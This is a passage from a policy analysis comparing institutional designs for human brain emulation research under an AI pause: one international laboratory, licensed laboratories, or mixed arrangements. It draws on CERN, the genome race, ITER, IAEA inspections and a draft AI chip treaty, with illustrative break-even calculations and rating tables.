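One laboratory can pursue more than one approach. CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, produces collisions for two large general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS. Separate teams designed them with different magnets and detectors, and each team analyses its own data. When both announced in July 2012 that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson, other physicists had much more reason to believe them than if only one team had looked for it.

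But both teams depend on the same accelerator. In September 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets and stopped both experiments for over a year. Rival teams at an emulation laboratory would also share a building, a power supply and probably a tissue store. They could check each other's choice of neuron model, but if a chemical treatment had damaged the brain they both used, both teams' results would be affected.

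The Manhattan Project also tried several methods at once. Its Oak Ridge plants enriched uranium in three ways, and the project made plutonium as an alternative. None of the enrichment methods worked well enough alone in time, so in 1945 engineers passed uranium through the plants in sequence, each enriching it further. The project could afford this because the American government was willing to pay almost anything to get a bomb quickly. The members of an emulation laboratory might see a second team as waste once they had paid for one set of microscopes.

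The project's leaders still set aside thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate uranium isotopes, and the physicist Philip Abelson developed it for the US Navy instead. The army project took it up only in 1944, when its other plants were having problems. It also gave up on gas centrifuges, which engineers in other countries later made the standard way to enrich uranium. If the Manhattan Project had held an exclusive right over all enrichment research, it might have gone without thermal diffusion during the war, and the world might have waited much longer for the centrifuge. That delay would have been welcome in one respect, because centrifuges can also enrich uranium for bombs.

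### What an outsider can do

The race to sequence the human genome shows most clearly what outside competition adds. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. Its laboratories first cut the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew, then sequenced each piece. In 1997 two researchers, James Weber and Eugene Myers, proposed a faster method, which was to break the whole genome into millions of small fragments, sequence them all and have a computer put them in order. The public project's leaders thought this too risky and kept to their own plan.

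A year later Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, to try the faster method, and Myers joined it. They tested it on the fruit fly genome before turning to the human one. The public laboratories responded by moving up their deadlines, and the Wellcome Trust, which funded the British part of the work, sharply increased its support. Both sides announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, and the public project finished its full version in 2003, two years early.

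An internal rival would have struggled to do this. Myers needed an employer who could approve his proposal after the public project had rejected it, and Venter needed money that the project's leaders didn't control. A director who runs two teams can also close one, or move its staff to the other when money runs short. The public project's leaders couldn't remove the pressure from Celera by reorganising.

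It isn't clear, though, how far Celera could have got by itself. It used the public project's published data in its assembly, and leaders of the public effort later argued that its result depended heavily on that data. Competition also did some harm, because Celera restricted the use of its data for a time. The economist Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), found that this reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by about 20 to 30%. A rival emulation project could do similar harm by keeping its data secret, and it would have much stronger reasons to do so.

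Celera's use of flies suggests a partial answer if the exclusive right covers only human brains. An outside group with a better scanning method could prove it on a mouse and publish the result. The international laboratory's managers would then have to explain why they were using a slower one. But if the managers ignored them, the outsiders could not scan a person themselves, so they would have less power than Venter had.

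### Large teams and late machines

Some evidence suggests that large teams are worse at producing new ideas. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). For each work they looked at later works that cited it or its sources. If *a* later works cite only the work itself, *b* cite both it and its sources, and *c* cite only the sources, its disruption score is

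*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it without its predecessors, and close to −1 if they cite them together. Wu and colleagues found that scores fell steadily as teams grew. Small teams were more likely than large ones to open up new directions rather than develop existing ones.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli challenge this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025). Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which lowers disruption scores even when the research is just as original. After adjusting for this, they found that the effect of team size was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more. The original finding is therefore weak support for keeping laboratories apart. It was also about the number of authors on a paper, not the size of their employer; CERN, for example, employs thousands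 of people, many of whom work in small groups. If the finding does hold, it matters more for research on the rules of learning, which may need a new idea, than for the scan, which mostly repeats a known procedure a billion times.

Multinational construction has a clearer record of delay. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea are building in southern France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to switch it on in about 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 and running the reactor on its full fuel mixture from 2039.

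The way the members share the work explains part of this. They mostly contribute components instead of cash, because each wants its own companies to learn how to make them. Sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel arrived with edges too uneven to weld together as planned, and workers had to repair them. A reactor of that size would have been hard for a single country to build too, and the pandemic added to the delay.

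An emulation laboratory could avoid some of these problems by buying its microscopes with members' cash. It would need thousands of copies of one fairly simple instrument rather than a few enormous parts that have to fit together, so a bad batch would be easier to replace. But its members would probably want the same industrial benefits as ITER's, and each might insist on making a share of the microscopes. Images of brain tissue from ten slightly different designs would be harder to join into one map. Companies and national laboratories are still building their own fusion machines while ITER is late. If an emulation laboratory with an exclusive right were eighteen years late, nobody else could do the work in the meantime, and the pause might not last that long.

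### A field that fits in one room

Brain emulation is such a small field that concentrating it in one laboratory might speed it up. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, according to State of Brain Emulation's *Press & Media*. CERN alone has about 2,500 staff. OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm, lists about 125 contributors after a decade, many of them volunteers.

Schons thinks this scattering holds the field back. Stephen Larson, who used to lead OpenWorm, said his team relied on other scientists' data and had no say in what they collected next. Recording live brains, scanning dead ones and building models require different skills, and academic groups usually specialise in one. Schons proposes a "brain fab", a central, heavily automated facility that would do all three. His examples include chip factories, which each run several electron microscopes, and diagnostic companies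 that process over 100,000 tests a day.

This is a good argument for building one large laboratory but a weak one for banning others. Schons asks for a shared mission and reliable funding, not an exclusive right, and Zanichelli and colleagues present new organisations as a complement to university research. The shortage of people doesn't rule out several laboratories either. Five hundred specialists could form five groups of 100, each about the size of the credited consortium that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Each group would need many more technicians, as would a single laboratory.

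A monopoly would cause more trouble for the specialists than for the technicians. If one laboratory employed 400 of the 500 specialists, its managers would effectively decide who had a career in human emulation. Its staff would also review most of the field's papers and advise most of the governments that funded it. Someone who thought the laboratory had chosen the wrong microscope could either stay quiet or leave to work on mouse brains. The neuroscientists who opposed Markram had better options. But specialists this rare would be hard to replace, so the managers would have to listen if a hundred of them threatened to leave together.

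The members could protect dissent by setting aside a fixed share of the research budget for work outside the laboratory and giving the managers no say over it. A critic could then at least show on a small animal that another method was better. This would cost little compared with a human scan, and would also give the members independent people to consult.

### If slower is safer

Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome slower research, because they think partial knowledge of the brain mainly helps AI developers. Their argument depends on the order of discoveries. Before anyone can emulate a person, researchers will learn how some types of neuron work, or how some synapses change over an hour. An accurate account of how one kind of neuron learns would be nowhere near enough to copy a person, but it might be enough to improve an AI system. AI companies also have far more money and engineers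 to exploit it than emulation researchers do.

On this view, machine learning makes the problem worse. An emulation project that doesn't know how part of the brain works might train an artificial network to fill the gap. The result might be more capable but less human, which would undermine the reason for trusting an emulation. The work would also show AI developers how to combine brain data with their own methods.

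The opposing estimate, that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day, comes from an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The appendix sorts 20 major advances in AI by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two owed it a lot: the idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. Five had a weak connection, and the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, had none. From this and from spending figures, the appendix estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI. It assumes $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, or less than a day, though the appendix's highest estimate is four days.

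Those who fear the research can reasonably answer that AI developers may have borrowed little from brain science because brain scientists have so far understood little about how brains learn. Researchers close to a working human emulation would understand far more, so the past rate of borrowing may be a poor guide. The appendix allows for a sudden discovery of this kind by assuming a 20% chance per decade of an insight that saves AI developers five years, or an average of one year saved per decade. The memo calls that generous, but a sudden discovery is also the case that matters most under a pause, when AI companies couldn't make the same progress in other ways.

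Even if the fear is justified, an exclusive right over human brains would slow down the wrong work. It would restrict the mapping of human wiring, which doesn't concern some of the people who worry about emulation research, because a map doesn't explain how brains learn. Universities everywhere could still study learning, which worries those people most. To gain much safety from delay, governments would have to restrict research on learning, and so regulate a large part of ordinary neuroscience.

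## Could licensed laboratories or a mixed design do as well?

Several licensed laboratories could try different microscopes and neuron models, and no single government would hold them all. But more laboratories would mean more places where somebody could break the rules. How much that matters depends on the licensing system. Governments that had agreed to a pause would already have built part of that system, because they would be counting AI chips and inspecting data centres.

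### A licensed laboratory in working order

Suppose a treaty allows four laboratories to scan human brains and run the resulting emulations, and forbids the work everywhere else. Each laboratory has filed its floor plans and must tell the inspectors before it moves a row of microscopes. Every microscope in the world that can resolve synapses is numbered in an international register, and its owner reports each sale, move and breakdown.

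When a donor dies, staff preserve the brain, weigh it and seal it in a numbered container, and two people sign for it at every later step. Inspectors compare these custody records with the microscopes' logs. If the logs show enough images for 1.3 brains but the records list only one, someone has to explain the difference. Resident inspectors can enter any room at any hour, and meters on the power supply show whether the computers are doing more than the laboratory has reported. Other inspectors can demand entry to any suspicious building in a member country.

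Nobody has built such a system for emulation, but some of its parts exist. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site. Brain banks keep records of their donors and samples. In Britain, the Human Tissue Authority licenses places that store human tissue for research and expects them to be able to trace it.

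No international equivalent exists for brains, and custody records cover only the brains that someone records. About 60 million people die each year, so a government that wanted an unrecorded brain could get one from a military hospital. The records would help to catch diversion at a licensed laboratory but would barely help to find an undeclared site.

The record of microscopes would be new. Manufacturers usually know who owns their instruments because they service them, but a government could build its own microscopes from ordinary parts. The record would also have to include bulk sales of the best scientific cameras, and many of those cameras go to laboratories that do no work on brains.

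### Rules to borrow from a chip treaty

The closest detailed model for a microscope record is the draft treaty on AI chips by Scher and colleagues. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. It would list the chips' locations, serial numbers and connections, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. A microscope record could use the same rules. The rule on broken equipment would be especially useful, because a laboratory could otherwise report a thousand microscopes as broken and send them elsewhere.

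Countries would accept inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic at registered data centres. The operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to check. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch them off. Chips that reliably reported their own use would make this easier, but Scher and colleagues think they are probably two to five years away.

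These methods would need some changes for emulation. Inspectors could check a declared run by restarting the emulation from a saved state and comparing a few seconds of activity with the log, but the emulated person might object to being run again. Inspectors would also need a test to tell whether a computation is an emulation, because the draft's methods mainly distinguish training an AI model from using one.

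The pause would provide inspectors and a chip register whether there was one emulation laboratory or four. A licensing system would not have to pay for them separately, so the cost of monitoring the world's computers is hardly a reason to prefer a monopoly.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. An emulation that needed 20,000 chips would be large enough to find, but a distilled one that needed 15 would fall just below the draft's registration limit. The draft also covers only chips made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, which would exclude old supercomputers such as the K computer, with its 45-nanometre chips. An emulation treaty would do better to count memory of every kind, since even a slow emulation has to store its synapses.

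Without changes, the draft might ban human emulation by accident. It defines AI broadly enough to include an emulated mind, and training as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by search or learning. An emulation that can form memories constantly changes its own synapses. If lawyers counted that as training, an emulation performing between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations after 12 to 39 days. The draft also allows restrictions on connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, if that research seems likely to lead to superintelligence. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions, but the American and Chinese governments could each veto them.

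Other clauses in the draft would strengthen a closed register. One treats unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. An emulation treaty could likewise presume that anyone scanning a whole human brain in synaptic detail at an unlisted site was making an emulation. This would give a licensing system much of what the 1946 board wanted from its red light. The draft also lets the head of the technical body tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, before governments have to agree. A similar power over microscopes would help if someone suddenly found a much faster way to scan.

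The draft also provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, at least ten times the number of people who work directly on emulation. As a precedent for helping those who lose their jobs, the paper cites a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Licensed laboratories would reduce the need for such a centre, because they could employ more of the specialists than a single laboratory could.

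### Surprise visits

The draft's rules for surprise visits would be too weak for emulation. A country would have up to 24 hours to open a suspected site, and officials could search anyone who left in the meantime. That is too little time to remove 1,600 microscopes, but someone could delete the key to an encrypted emulation file in seconds. No country would have to accept more than 20 visits a year.

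A more serious weakness is that the treaty's executive council must approve each visit unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under that convention a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested a visit in the convention's first 25 years. The drafters of an emulation treaty should probably copy the convention's rule and expect governments to request visits rarely. The search for undeclared sites would have the same weakness if there were a single laboratory.

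### The cost of watching many sites

In 2024 the IAEA applied nuclear safeguards in 190 countries and made more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 sites. It made about as many checks in 2023, when its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per site, or an average of 38 inspectors in the field each day.

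The IAEA extends this small amount of fieldwork with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. These work well for uranium in a locked store because it is rarely moved. An emulation laboratory would need more inspectors on site because its staff would handle tissue and files every day. Keeping ten inspectors at each of four laboratories every day would take 14,600 inspector-days a year, slightly more than all the IAEA's fieldwork.

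The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards is roughly €150 million a year, or a little over €10,000 for each day inspectors spend in the field. Most of that pays for analysts, equipment and laboratories rather than travel. At the same rate, inspecting the four emulation laboratories would cost about €160 million a year, which is small compared with the billions each might spend on microscopes.

Governments may still be reluctant to pay. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets. The regular budget covers inspections, but new methods depend increasingly on voluntary contributions. Emulation inspectors would constantly need new methods, because a scan would require fewer and fewer microscopes. If a few rich members paid for this work, they could influence which kinds of cheating the inspectors learned to detect.

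Funding also can't guarantee inspectors access. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026). It later resumed some work, then stopped all field checks again in February 2026 because of the fighting. By June 2026 it had carried out a routine inspection at the Bushehr power station but had gone almost a year without access to the bombed sites. Its director general told the board that the agency had lost track of the nuclear material there (IAEA, 2026). According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the agency could reach no conclusion for 2025 about the material it couldn't check, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

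If inspectors get back into a nuclear site, they can weigh the uranium they find and work out how much is missing. Inspectors could not tell from an emulation file whether somebody had copied it while they were away, and four days would be long enough to copy it. A war involving the host of a single laboratory would interrupt inspection of all the world's lawful emulation work. With four licensed laboratories, a war might interrupt inspection at only one, but the government there would own the laboratory and could use it however it liked.

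Inspectors also need the right to look for unregistered work. The IAEA's additional protocols are separate agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access. The EU calls them indispensable for showing that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, but not every country has accepted one. An emulation treaty should include such access from the start, since governments might refuse to add it later.

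### Reserving only the human work

A mixed design could reserve human scanning and human emulations for the international laboratory and license other laboratories to work on animals and methods.

This arrangement would take little inspection. If 160 mouse laboratories were each inspected for 11 days a year, the average for a nuclear site, the total would be 1,760 days, about an eighth of the IAEA's annual fieldwork. Scientists outside the international laboratory could still test other methods, and governments could ask them whether the laboratory's staff were right.

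The licensed laboratories would gradually become more dangerous, though. Suppose a country has ten mouse laboratories with 20 fast microscopes each. If the government seized all 200, scanning one human brain would take 80 years at the speed assumed earlier. If imaging became five times faster every decade and the laboratories replaced their microscopes, 200 of the new ones could scan a brain in just over three years by the late 2040s. The treaty's members could lower the limit on microscopes to compensate, but scientists would probably complain each time. This design would also do nothing about seizure by the host or capture of the laboratory.

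### Two or three sites in rival countries

One international owner could have sites in, for example, the United States, China and a third country, which is close to what the 1946 board wanted for atomic energy. If the three sites shared 16,000 fast microscopes equally, a host country that seized its share would need three years to scan a brain, instead of the one year it would take with all of them. The other members would still have two thirds of the equipment.

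Each site would also need its own copy of the emulation files. Otherwise, a country that seized the site it hosts might be the only one with a working emulation. Keeping copies at three sites would give thieves three places to try. Splitting the encryption keys among governments would help protect stored files but not running emulations.

A serious quarrel between the United States and China could also turn the sites into rival national laboratories. Both governments would already have a scanning hall on their own soil, so a race could start within a week. If the only laboratory were in a neutral country, a government that withdrew would have trained staff but no scanning hall.

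*CERN for AI*, a Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, recommends that a European AI laboratory have one hub for researchers and between one and five separate hubs for computers. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The researchers would work in one place because experts are scarce and learn from one another. The computers could go wherever there is space and reliable clean power, but not in too many places, because chips that train one model need very fast connections.

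The argument for one talent hub applies well to emulation, where the shortage of specialists is much worse, but the argument for several computing hubs is weaker. Juijn and colleagues envisage five hubs, each with about 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. If each emulation needs the memory of 20,000 H100s, one such hub has enough memory for about nine. On that measure alone, an emulation laboratory would need more than one hub mainly for political balance.

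The plan also has two levels of security, one for open research and one for sensitive work. An emulation laboratory could publish its animal research and guard its human files. However, the stricter level is meant at first to resist ordinary operations by the best state hackers. Juijn and colleagues leave protection against those hackers' top-priority operations for later, but the world's only human emulation files would be a top-priority target from the first day.

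### One approved site per country

Governments may refuse to give up all their national laboratories, as they did with nerve agents. A treaty could then allow each country one site. Each government would have its own laboratory, so no host could leave the others with nothing by seizing one. The sites could also try different methods.

But each site would belong to the government most able to misuse it. Resident inspectors could count the brains that went through the scanning hall, since a scan takes months. Copies of the files would be much harder to count, and each government would have its own files from the start.

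It would also matter how many countries used their right to a site. By June 2025, 191 states had nuclear safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but very few governments could afford to scan a human brain today. If, by the late 2040s, a set of 64 microscopes could scan one in ten years, the whole set would cost only $11 million to $16 million at today's price per microscope. Dozens of governments could then claim their site. A treaty that allowed only a few named countries to have a site would avoid this, though the others would probably call it a cartel.

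### Scanning in one country, running in another

The members could instead put the microscopes in one country, the reconstruction of the wiring in a second and the computers that run emulations in a third. In theory, no host would then hold all three.

The first difficulty is moving the images. Even compressed, the images of one brain would take up 8 to 22 exabytes. Sending 8 exabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 20 years, so the laboratory would need dozens of such connections or convoys carrying drives, and either would give thieves more chances. Scanning and tracing in the same country would leave only the finished file to move, but the first host would then have both the images and the file.

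The last host would also have all it needed to run and copy the emulation, though it couldn't make a new one without microscopes. Separating the steps therefore protects future scans much better than it protects finished emulations. The members could improve this by having three countries each trace a third of the brain, so that only the last host saw the whole wiring diagram.

Each host could also stop the work. If each had an independent 2% chance a year of doing so, the chance that at least one of three hosts would stop it within 25 years would be 78%, compared with 40% for a single host. Some stoppages would be brief, and the members could find a new site for the computers fairly easily, but replacing the only scanning hall would take years.

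### A break-even calculation

A rough model with illustrative numbers shows how safety and delay trade off. If the pause collapses at a constant yearly rate *h* and the first human emulation takes *T* years, the chance that the pause lasts until then is *e*^(−*hT*), where *e* is about 2.718.

Licensed laboratories might finish in 20 years, but suspicion about what each government was doing might raise the rate at which the pause collapses to 5% a year. The pause would then last long enough with probability *e*^(−1), or 37%. A single laboratory might take 25 years but reduce the rate to 3% a year, which gives a probability of *e*^(−0.75), or 47%. If the single laboratory reduced the rate only to 4%, the probability would be 37% under either design.

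The single laboratory might also be captured before it produced anything its members could use. If its chance of capture were 22 percentage points higher than the licensed laboratories', its chance of success would fall from 47% to 37%, and it would lose its advantage over them. This assumes that capture is no worse than a collapse. If capture did as much harm as a successful emulation did good, an extra 11% chance of capture would be enough to remove the advantage.

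| Assumption changed | Licensed laboratories | Single laboratory | Extra chance of capture that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 47% | 22% |
| Single laboratory takes 20 years | 37% | 55% | 33% |
| Single laboratory takes 30 years | 37% | 41% | 10% |
| Both rates of collapse halved | 61% | 69% | 12% |
| Both rates of collapse are 5% | 37% | 29% | No gain to cancel |

The result depends most on how much the single laboratory reduces the rate of collapse, and nobody has any data on that. A pause could fail for many reasons unrelated to emulation. Scher and colleagues mention AI projects in countries outside the agreement and secret projects within it, and say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. If disputes about emulation caused only a fifth of the 5% risk, the single laboratory would have to prevent every one of them to break even.

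The time to the first emulation is slightly easier to guess, though Schons's forecast could be wrong by decades. The delay from putting everything in one laboratory is much less certain, and gathering so few specialists in one place might even speed up their work. A historian could perhaps estimate how often factions capture international bodies, but that estimate might not apply to this laboratory, because none of those bodies has had workers it could copy.

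Assuming a constant rate may also favour the single laboratory. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If restrictions on research slowed that trend without stopping it, secret AI projects would still get easier, and the last years of the pause would be the most dangerous. If the single laboratory kept the rate at 3% for the first 20 years but it rose to 6% for the last five, the chance of success would fall from 47% to 41%.

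### The designs compared

The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each design would protect against each danger and serve the science. They assume competent inspectors and current scanning technology.

| Design | Diversion | Undeclared sites | Host seizure | Theft | Capture | Diversity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, one site | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
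| The same, with animal and method work licensed | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| One owner, two or three sites in rival countries | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Scanning, reconstruction and running in different countries | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| One approved site per country | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |
| Many licensed laboratories | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |

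Some ratings depend on the number of sites. Three or four licensed laboratories with plenty of inspectors would do better on diversion and theft than 20, but governments could still misuse their own laboratories. The "good" rating for capture means only that nobody could gain control of all the world's lawful emulation work at once, though a dictator could still control the laboratory in his own country.

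The ratings for speed are the least certain. The international designs rate poorly because of ITER's delays, but licensed laboratories could also be slow if they shared one budget. How much each danger matters also depends on what the reader expects. Someone who thinks the first theft would do most of the harm should give theft more weight than diversity. Someone who expects emulations to become cheap should worry more about capture.

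A mixed design could combine licences for animal research with two or three international sites in rival countries. It would handle diversion, undeclared sites and seizure by a host country well, but theft would remain a serious weakness. There would be no human emulation file to steal until the first scan, so the members would have until then to improve their security.
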